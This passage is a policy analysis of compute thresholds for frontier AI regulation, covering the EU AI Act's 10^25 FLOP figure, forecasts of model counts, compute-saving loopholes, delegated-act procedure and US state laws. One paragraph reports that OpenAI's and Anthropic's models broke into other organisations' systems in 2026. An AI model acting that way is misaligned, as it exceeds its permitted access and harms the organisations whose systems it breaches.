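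GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, although the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. If the threshold followed the compute of the best models rather than the largest, it would grow at that slower pace and reach at most 3.7 × 10^25 by December 2026.

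The gap between 3.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^27 comes from a difference in definition. The Act's wording supports the lower end, because Article 3 compares models by their capabilities and does not mention size. However, Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary, because developers had found a way to improve models with unusually little compute and would return to larger training runs once they had exhausted it.

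### How many models pass the threshold

Counting models shows the drift more directly than either rate and helps a regulator plan its staffing. The number of known models above 10^25 FLOP grew from four at the end of 2023 to about 30 by April 2025. Epoch AI's list later reached 33 models, made by about a dozen developers. Its researchers think another 22 models are below the threshold but cannot rule them out. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

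These counts lag behind model releases. On 30 December 2024, Epoch AI's database showed around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP, but a few months later its count for the end of that year was 24. The figures for individual models are also uncertain. Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Several models in the database are listed at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could determine whether they count as above the threshold.

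Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast model counts up to 2028. They first projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of one published forecast (3.4) and the historical trend in training (6.3). They assigned 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took 90% of the compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying inputs such as the share of compute that goes to the largest run.

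| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The table gives Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, with the 90% range in brackets. They expect more models to cross each threshold every year than the year before. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on hardware investment and gives a similar number for 10^26, about 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is about 10 in its low scenario and about 80 in its high scenario.

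The agreement between the two forecasts is only limited reassurance, because both draw on the same Epoch AI dataset. That dataset includes only notable models, such as those that were expensive, widely cited or heavily used, so it is fairly complete near the frontier and thin below it. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP and classed only 156 of them as notable. The further a fixed threshold falls behind the leading models, the more the forecasts undercount the models above it. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% range. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check did not test it on new data.

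A count of models is also not a count of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never go on sale in the EU, and that some generate only images or video and so may not be general-purpose. On the other hand, companies that heavily modify a model may take on duties of their own.

They also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though the 90% range is wide, from 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run gives 6 to 8 a year. The December 2023 proportion of one fifth would fall between the two.

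A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload stable, but it lets one company's decisions change every other company's duties. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, and Grok-3 were that run, it would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are both below that, though neither model became less capable when xAI trained Grok-3. Epoch AI avoids this problem by defining a frontier model as one that was among the five largest by training compute when it was released.

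### What training compute leaves out

The calculation so far assumes that operations are all worth about the same. But developers have several ways to get more capability from each operation, or to move the work to where it doesn't count toward the legal threshold.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, reduced the compute needed to train GPT-5. From about September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason step by step made the small share of compute used after pre-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training needed for the same performance by a factor of ten. In its illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training can get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. The EU's count includes the later compute but not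 the $180 million of pre-training it replaces, so a model's total can drop from well above 10^25 to well below it without the model getting worse.

A developer can also improve a model's performance by using more compute when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, it can replace even more. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses around 10^11 per request. If it uses 10^14, on their figures it performs like a model trained with 10^26, although the compute that counts legally is still a tenth of the EU threshold.

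Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many companies would do this merely to avoid regulation, because it makes every answer a thousand times more expensive. This is a good argument for products with millions of users but a poor one for misuse, since someone who wants help with a weapon needs only a few good answers and may be willing to pay for them.

Reusing existing models also saves compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can cut compute by up to tenfold. They describe a developer who trains a model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a small model distilled from it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, published after they wrote, close this gap if one company makes both models and reports the large one honestly. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines also count the large model's compute toward versions compressed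 by storing its numbers less precisely.

Another technique is to enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parts and then train the result. Studies collected by Pistillo and Villalobos found that this used 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. In one of them, the small starting model took only 1% of the total compute, and the saving was still about half. With that saving, a run that would have needed 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP could finish just below the EU threshold, even with every operation counted.

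Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on selected data, can make it unclear who is responsible for the model. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that an extra 15% of training compute is enough to detectably improve a model's general ability, and suggest counting fine-tuning above that level. The Commission's guidelines set a higher line for outside companies. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 30%, the total is 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. But the original provider stayed below the 10^25 threshold and the second company stayed below a third, so neither is presumed to have a model with systemic risk. The one-third test is only indicative,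 and the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk.

Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the threshold itself for such savings, for instance by applying a threshold of 10^24 in the EU to models built by reuse. A regulator who does this risks counting the same saving twice. MIRI's catch-up rate includes training after pre-training, so a threshold lowered based on that rate already accounts for much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The 2.8-fold rate covers only pre-training, so a separate correction on top of it would be justified.

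## Changing the EU's 10^25 threshold by delegated act

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a binding measure that changes non-essential parts of a law, so the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, do not have to pass a new law. Three years after negotiators settled on 10^25, the Commission does not appear to have used this power, although governments and researchers have pressed it to. It can also apply the rules to individual models below the threshold and exempt individual models above it.

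### A duty with no deadline

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, but only "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. That wording could support raising or lowering the thresholds. The article sets no date, no review interval and no test for when a change is necessary.

The European Parliament and Council have given the Commission less discretion over some other delegated acts. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlaps between the Act and product-safety law by 2 August 2027. Where a law sets no deadline, the Commission may decide when to act, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains.

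A deadline also makes a duty much easier to enforce in court. In 2015, the EU's General Court ruled in a case brought by Sweden that the Commission had broken the law by not adopting delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, which were due by December 2013. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to prove to the judges that a change had become necessary, and experts disagree about that.

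Besides changing the number, the Commission may "supplement benchmarks and indicators", for instance by adding a test score that triggers the same presumption. It cannot use Article 51(3) to rewrite the duties or the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3. It probably also cannot replace compute with another measure, such as the number of users, which Meyers and colleagues prefer, because supplementing a list does not normally include deleting items from it. Critics who want to replace compute would therefore have to persuade Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

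### From a draft to a change in the law

Article 97 requires the Commission to consult experts chosen by the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Under a 2016 agreement between the institutions, Parliament and Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. None of this advice is binding, and the national experts have no vote.

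Once the Commission adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months, and the act can take effect early only if both say they will not object. Either can block the act by objecting, but neither can amend it. If the Commission set the threshold at 10^26 and Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept or reject the Commission's figure.

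Objecting to a delegated act is hard because absences and abstentions in effect count against the objection. Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720). The Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In July 2022, 278 members of Parliament voted to object to a delegated act that classed some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable, and 328 voted against objecting. An objection required 353 votes at the time, so it would have failed even if no one had voted against it.

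The Council's objection procedure favours the Commission's choice, whether that is to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, so if both supported a higher threshold, nearly every other government would have to object to block it. If they opposed a lower threshold, they would need 18 more governments to object with them.

Suppose the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 February 2027. It could take effect at the start of May, or at the start of August if Parliament or Council asked for more time. A provider that finished training a 4 × 10^25 FLOP model in March would still have to notify the Commission under the old threshold, even if everyone expected the threshold to rise to 10^26.

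The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the end of the period, by about November 2028. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation prevents further delegated acts but leaves existing ones in force, so Parliament could not use it to undo a new threshold after the objection period.

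The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold or the Commission's power to amend it. It took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendment left Article 51, Article 52 and Annex XIII as they were. It replaced three paragraphs of Article 97, but only to add two new powers to the lists there, and the terms for Article 51(3) stayed the same. Parliament and Council therefore kept the number and renewed their instructions to the Commission while they were amending the Act. This is weak evidence that they still thought 10^25 was right, since they could reasonably have left the matter to the Commission.

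### What only Parliament and Council may decide

A delegated act must also respect Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A law may delegate to the Commission only the power to supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements", and it must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves.

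The treaty does not define "essential". In a 2012 case about rules for patrolling the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature, such as weighing conflicting interests. The Court decides this on objective grounds, so Parliament and Council cannot make an essential element non-essential by listing it in Article 97.

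The compute figure looks non-essential on this test, though not by a wide margin. It only creates a presumption, and the legislature itself defined the class of models and the duties. But the figure largely determines which companies face the heaviest duties in practice, and setting it involves weighing safety against cost. A tenfold rise supported by evidence is probably within the Commission's power. A rise to 10^30, which no developer is likely to reach for years, would in effect repeal the presumption, and only the legislature should be able to do that.

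Unlike some other parts of the Act, Article 51(3) has no explicit rule against lowering protection. The Commission can remove a use of AI from the high-risk list only if the removal does not reduce the overall level of protection, and the European Parliament and Council attached the same condition to the new power over product-safety overlaps. Anyone challenging a higher compute threshold would therefore have to argue from the Act's general aims and the phrase "state of the art". The legislators may have left out such a rule because they expected the threshold to rise at times, or they may not have thought about it.

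### Designating a model below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold. Because each decision concerns a single model, Parliament and Council have no right to object. The provider can challenge the decision in court or, after six months, ask the Commission to reassess the model, giving new and detailed reasons.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

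- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users

Apart from the presumption about 10,000 business users, the annex sets no minimum scores and does not say how much each criterion counts.

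Suppose a company distils another developer's leading model into a small one, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model would look ordinary on parameters, data and compute, so the case for designation would depend on its users and on tests that someone would have to run. If the company let anyone download it, the model might have no registered users, and the Commission would have only the tests to rely on.

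The Commission also has to learn that such a model exists. Providers of general-purpose models must document how much compute they used, and the Commission's AI Office can request the documents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself. But the Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duty unless they are already in the systemic-risk class, so the Commission may know least about the models that are easiest to copy and modify.

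The scientific panel is supposed to help with this. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026, ten months after the duties began. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and can choose whether to investigate or designate the model.

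Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has cited the panel's advice in defending the Act's ability to keep pace with AI, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This defence is reasonable for a few unusual models but less convincing as an answer to drift, because each designation needs its own evidence and decision, while a numerical threshold applies to everyone at once. At the rates of efficiency improvement described earlier, the number of candidates for designation would grow each year. The Omnibus does at least require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources.

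### Releasing a model above the threshold

Article 52(2) lets a provider rebut the presumption for a model above the threshold, but the rebuttal must be based on the model's "specific characteristics". For a model that newer ones have overtaken, a rebuttal could have the same effect as a higher threshold. For example, the provider of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could submit test results showing that it is well behind the leading models. But Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. A single delegated act could remove the presumption for all of them, whereas rebuttal could take up to 53 separate submissions, and the Commission would have to assess each one.

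The legislators also expected rebuttals to be exceptional. If the Commission accepted them for half of the models above the threshold, the presumption would be wrong half the time, which would be a strong reason to amend it. The rate of successful rebuttals may be the best evidence the Commission could collect about whether 10^25 is too low. It is better evidence than the number of models above the threshold because it reflects what those models can do.

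Raising the threshold would not automatically remove the 53 models from the systemic-risk class either. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, regardless of its training compute, and Article 52(1) requires its provider to notify the Commission. GPT-5, for example, would probably fall below a threshold of 10^26, but it was OpenAI's leading model at release, so under the Act's wording it would still have been in the class.

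A higher threshold does change the burden of proof. A provider below it that does not come forward avoids the extra duties until the Commission finds its model and makes the case for applying them. This may make little difference to the developers of leading models, which regulators watch closely. For a less prominent company with a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it could in practice end the extra duties.

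### The dispute over raising the number

In a paper of 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, the criteria and the indicators by 2 August, when the duties would begin (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). It did not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. The paper was France's contribution to a planned package of simplified EU rules, and in it France also asked for a pause in new legislation and more support for European AI start-ups. A delegated act suited those wishes because it could change which firms carry the duties without changing the law itself.

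The Commission had barely enough time to change the threshold by 2 August. It would have had to adopt the delegated act by the beginning of May, or by the beginning of February if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period. It adopted no act by either date, and the duties began with the threshold still at 10^25.

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi reported that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism in Article 52(2), so they presumably wanted a route that more providers could use. Their support for revision does not by itself mean that they wanted a higher threshold.

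The two governments' stated reason, relief for their own firms, is a weak legal basis for a delegated act. Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and the Court of Justice can annul an act that uses a power for another purpose. A delegated act justified by compliance costs would therefore be open to challenge. This may be part of why the Commission preferred to keep the threshold apart from its wider simplification of digital rules, although Bertuzzi's report gives no reason. The Joint Research Centre study's argument that older models are probably safe is a better legal basis for 10^26, but its point about limited testing capacity has the same weakness as the governments' reason.

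Among companies, Cohere criticized the use of compute as the basis for a threshold. The main proposal for a lower number came from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, who suggested 10^24 for models built by reusing existing ones. No government seems to have taken it up.

The Commission planned to brief the member states at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September 2025. In February 2026 an internal note, which the news service MLex saw and LexisNexis summarised, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The top priority was the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, though it was unclear whether that meant they would not change in 2026.

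If the Commission raised the threshold before updating Annex XIII, it would have to rely more on designation to catch capable models below the new number, using criteria that legislators wrote in 2023. The annex mentions neither distillation nor the compute a model uses when it answers. Updating it also requires a delegated act under Article 97, so the Commission could make both changes together.

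Two months after the note, the Commission still had not committed to a new threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI*, called the issue an early test of whether regulators can adapt the Act while keeping it predictable for companies. These goals conflict because providers plan training runs many months ahead and need to know which duties will apply at the end. But waiting has not produced predictability either, because since January 2025 companies have had to plan around a threshold that two large governments want to change and that the Commission has a duty to keep current.

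Public debate shifted to enforcement in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the EU to enforce the Act fully, check the compute and test results that providers declare, and support an international board for AI stability. None of these requests concerns the level of the threshold, but checking declared compute matters at either 10^25 or 10^26, because the presumption depends on figures that providers supply.

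The incidents do little to settle whether 10^26 is a better threshold than 10^25. They involved models from leading developers, which should be in the class under either number, so they provide no evidence about models between the two. They probably make raising the threshold harder to defend politically, because the Commission would be loosening a safety rule while questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety failures.

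As of late November 2026, the Commission appears to have published no draft or adopted delegated act on the threshold. Uuk's account of the AI Board's meeting on 18 November includes a review of technological developments but no proposal for a new number. The Board next meets in early March 2027. An act adopted in December could not take effect before March unless both Parliament and Council gave up their right to object.

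## Choosing who may revise a threshold

The EU lets its executive, the Commission, revise the threshold, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council. A legislature can also keep that power, ask an agency for advice, let an agency set the threshold by rule, or give the power to the head of government or an international body. These decision-makers differ in how quickly they can act, how much they know about AI, who can hold them accountable and how easily regulated companies can influence them.

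Three American states are easier to compare because their laws start from the same figures. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of September 2025, New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. All three place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They differ on who may revise these figures.

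### The legislature alone

If a statute sets a threshold and gives nobody else the power to change it, changing it takes another statute. Illinois's emergency management agency administers the state's law in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An agency can usually clarify a statutory definition but not override it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Administering the Illinois law therefore does not by itself allow the agency to replace the 10^26 threshold.

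An earlier Californian bill, *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A state agency could revise the compute threshold, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold, apart from an adjustment for inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the bill to models below the cost threshold by lowering the compute threshold.

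Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $160 million and the price of compute falls by 30% a year. A $100 million cost floor initially exempts every run below 6.25 × 10^25 operations. Two years later, the 10^26 run costs $78 million, and the floor exempts every run below about 1.3 × 10^26. If an agency then lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 to catch models that had become more capable for their size, it would not cover any more models, because the cost floor would still exempt them.

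Legislatures are slow, and they know less about AI than a specialised agency can. But a statute has more democratic legitimacy, and several legal challenges that can overturn an agency's rule don't apply to it. State legislatures also face the obstacle of getting the governor's signature. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". The changes brought it into line with California's law.

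Legislatures are also vulnerable to lobbying. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue figure at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million as part of a package of changes "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The latest amendments were printed less than a week before the hearing, and the analysis warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Legislatures can evidently move fast at the end of a session, when outsiders find it hardest to follow them.

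### An agency that advises

The same package of changes to SB 53 removed the state attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final law instead requires the California Department of Technology to advise. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department "shall make recommendations about whether and how to update" three definitions, including the 10^26 figure (the provision is reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The department reports its recommendations to the legislature, which has no duty to act on them. Only the legislature can update the definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out, though some commentary, including Lawfare's, says the department can.

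SB 53 also settles the question of what the threshold is for, which the EU left open. Its threshold is meant to track the frontier, since the department must advise on how to keep the definition applying "to foundation models at the frontier". According to the findings at the start of the law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which may need further legislation. The department would therefore probably exceed its mandate if it sought to lower the threshold to cover such models.

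The department must weigh input from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour compute over test scores, and they do not include whether models just below the threshold are dangerous.

Advice takes a long time to become law. The department accepted public input only until the end of May 2026. If its first report arrives on time and the legislature passes a bill in 2027, the new threshold will normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the input period closed. At the published growth rates of four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs would grow nine- to 13-fold over those 19 months. The department's ordinary work does little to prepare it for this subject, since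 its main statutory task is to approve and oversee the state's own IT projects.

New York gives its agency less guidance than California does on what to recommend, but more power. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that must report yearly from 2028 and include "recommended updates to this article, if any". The act lists no criteria for these recommendations and does not single out the threshold. The office may also make rules to implement the law, a power California's department does not have over SB 53.

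That matters because all three laws leave hard questions about what counts. Under the Californian and New York definitions, a model's total includes later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model. Lawfare discusses the example of Airbnb fine-tuning Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, for customer service. If the original training counts toward Airbnb's total, Airbnb might become a frontier developer. If it doesn't, firms whose products run on modified open models near the frontier could escape coverage. New York's office could probably settle this by rule, and its decision might change who is covered more than a new compute threshold would.

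### An agency that makes rules

SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring the Government Operations Agency, under section 11547.6, to "issue regulations to update" the thresholds of 10^26 for new models and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. Unlike SB 53, it would have required the agency to make the definition fit models that "pose significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms", so the agency could have lowered the number for a risky class of models far behind the frontier. Among other factors, the agency would have had to consider how much compute went into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause such harm.

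A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve any regulation before it could take effect. The bill reserved seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, for two academics, and for one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. It barred members from taking instructions or holding a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But the governor appointed five of the nine, and whoever appointed a member could remove them at will. A governor who disliked a proposed threshold could have replaced a majority of the board, although the state Senate had to confirm each new choice.

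The version of SB 1047 sent to the governor had an updating mechanism beyond an inflation adjustment, although Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say the final draft had none. They were right, though, to warn in April 2025 that Californian bills would lose their updating provisions unless someone championed them. Five months later, SB 53 lost the attorney general's updating power.

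Rulemaking is faster than legislation in principle, but often not by much. A US federal agency normally publishes its proposal, takes comments, answers them, publishes a final rule and waits at least 30 days before the rule applies. White House review adds several months for the most important rules. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects agencies' own estimates, which range from six months to more than four years. The average is a year and a half at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability would be five times too high after a year and a half and 47 times too high after three and a half years.

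Agencies can skip steps in rulemaking for "good cause". One agency did this for decades when it set weekly limits on the sale of farm produce, because it could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the waiting period for a rule that stopped sales of advanced AI chips to China. A legislature can also shorten the procedure by statute, for instance by letting the agency issue a rule before taking comments. How quickly an agency can revise a threshold therefore depends largely on the statute.

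### The head of government

A president can set a threshold in a day by executive order. Executive Order 14110 set its 10^26 figure as a placeholder and directed the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that would replace it. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both the threshold and the department's power under the order to revise it.

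South Korea's version is sturdier because the safety duties are in a statute and only the threshold is set by decree. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies those duties to systems whose training compute reaches a level that the National Assembly left to presidential decree, currently 10^26. A president can change that level by issuing a new decree after discussion in the cabinet, without a vote in the Assembly. A later president could not abolish the duties by decree, but could come close by raising the threshold far enough.

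American controls on exporting supercomputers show how such a power can work out over time. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Then the measure stopped reflecting what computers could do, and for several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the controls were ineffective at best. The executive raised the limit quickly enough but was much slower to replace the measure, a change no company had the same reason to press for.

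A head of government answers to voters, but on so many issues that few people will base their vote on a compute threshold. Lobbyists also have only one office to persuade.

### A body outside the country

A treaty limiting the size of training runs, as MIRI has proposed, would need a way to change the limit without renegotiating the whole text. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a procedure for its lists of controlled chemicals. Its executive council recommends a change, which takes effect unless a member state objects within 90 days. If any state objects, the conference of all members decides. After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning with a Novichok nerve agent, the members took until November 2019 to agree to add that family of chemicals, even though almost nobody defended its use.

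An international compute threshold would be harder to revise, since some members would have leading AI companies to protect and others would not. Either side could force a full debate, so the existing threshold would usually stay in place. That would prevent gradual loosening, but it would also stop members from lowering the threshold when smaller runs become more dangerous.

Countries can get some of the same effect without a treaty. Congress defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately maintained list of standards, and the definition follows new editions automatically. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a US statute can do this but a regulation cannot, because an agency must name the edition it means. A statute could likewise cover whatever models a standards body lists. SB 53 contains a weak form of this idea, since California's department must align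 its advice with any federal definition, including any threshold in it, as far as the law's purposes allow.

### What American law lets Congress hand over

Drafters of a federal version of SB 1047 would face three constitutional and legal limits that European drafters do not. These limits apply to federal agencies, while state courts apply their own rules to state agencies.

Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress may not give its power to legislate to an agency. The Supreme Court has long required only that the statute contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it has accepted very vague principles. It has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for a stricter test, under which Congress must make the policy decisions and may leave agencies only the details. The Court kept the lenient test in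 2025, when it upheld the fund that subsidises rural telephone and internet services. A drafter can still prepare for the stricter test by stating in the statute whether the threshold follows the frontier or a fixed level of ability, since that is the main policy decision and the rest is mostly measurement.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require an agency that claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine by name in 2022, against a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical statute that lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for a licensing scheme. In its example, the department uses a compute threshold for ten years, until somebody invents a kind of AI that needs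 little compute. If the department then added a capability test, a sceptical court might hold that Congress had never clearly authorised the change.

The third limit is *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Court ended Chevron deference, the decades-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

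A dispute about electric motors shows how court review of agency definitions has changed. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 the court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the court would choose between the two definitions itself, unless it found that Congress had given the department the power to define the term.

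The same could happen to a compute threshold. An early draft of SB 1047 set a fixed-capability target by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If a federal statute used these words without saying who calculates the equivalent number each year, a company just above an agency's figure could ask a judge to recalculate it. The agency's figure would be much easier to defend if the statute expressly gave the agency power to publish it.

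The three limits together make it hard to choose how much to delegate. If Congress authorises changes only to the compute figure, the power should hold up in court but becomes useless once compute stops tracking ability. If it authorises changes to any technical condition, the agency can adapt, but a large extension invites a lawsuit. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would decide what rules constrain AI. The Institute for Law & AI's paper argues that she somewhat overstated the point, since Congress can still delegate in plain words. To do that, however, Congress would have to know in advance which words it will need.

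### Three objections to agency updating

Arnold and Bernardo, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names, identify three worries about letting agencies revise thresholds and propose a remedy for each.

One worry about letting an agency revise a threshold is that a company's duties could change between planning a training run and finishing it. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at fixed intervals, with set procedures and consistent timelines. Companies would then know when a change can come, but not how large it will be. A company with a run at 8 × 10^25 cares more about whether the new threshold is 9 × 10^25 or 10^25 than about the date of the announcement, so a complete answer would also limit the size of each change. Even without such limits, fixed reviews are enough to justify preferring agencies to legislatures on this point, because a legislature gives no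 schedule and can multiply a figure by five in a single package of amendments, as California's did.

Critics also fear that an agency will stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause stating how far updates may go. *Loper Bright* strengthens this safeguard because judges now interpret the clause independently instead of deferring to the agency. Their sample clause, however, is weaker than the general idea. It would let an update cover a model that leads the field in some domain (a frontier target) or one that substantially raises the risk of a named harm (close to a fixed-capability target). Either ground is enough, so an agency could raise the threshold one year to follow the frontier and lower it the next to follow the risk.

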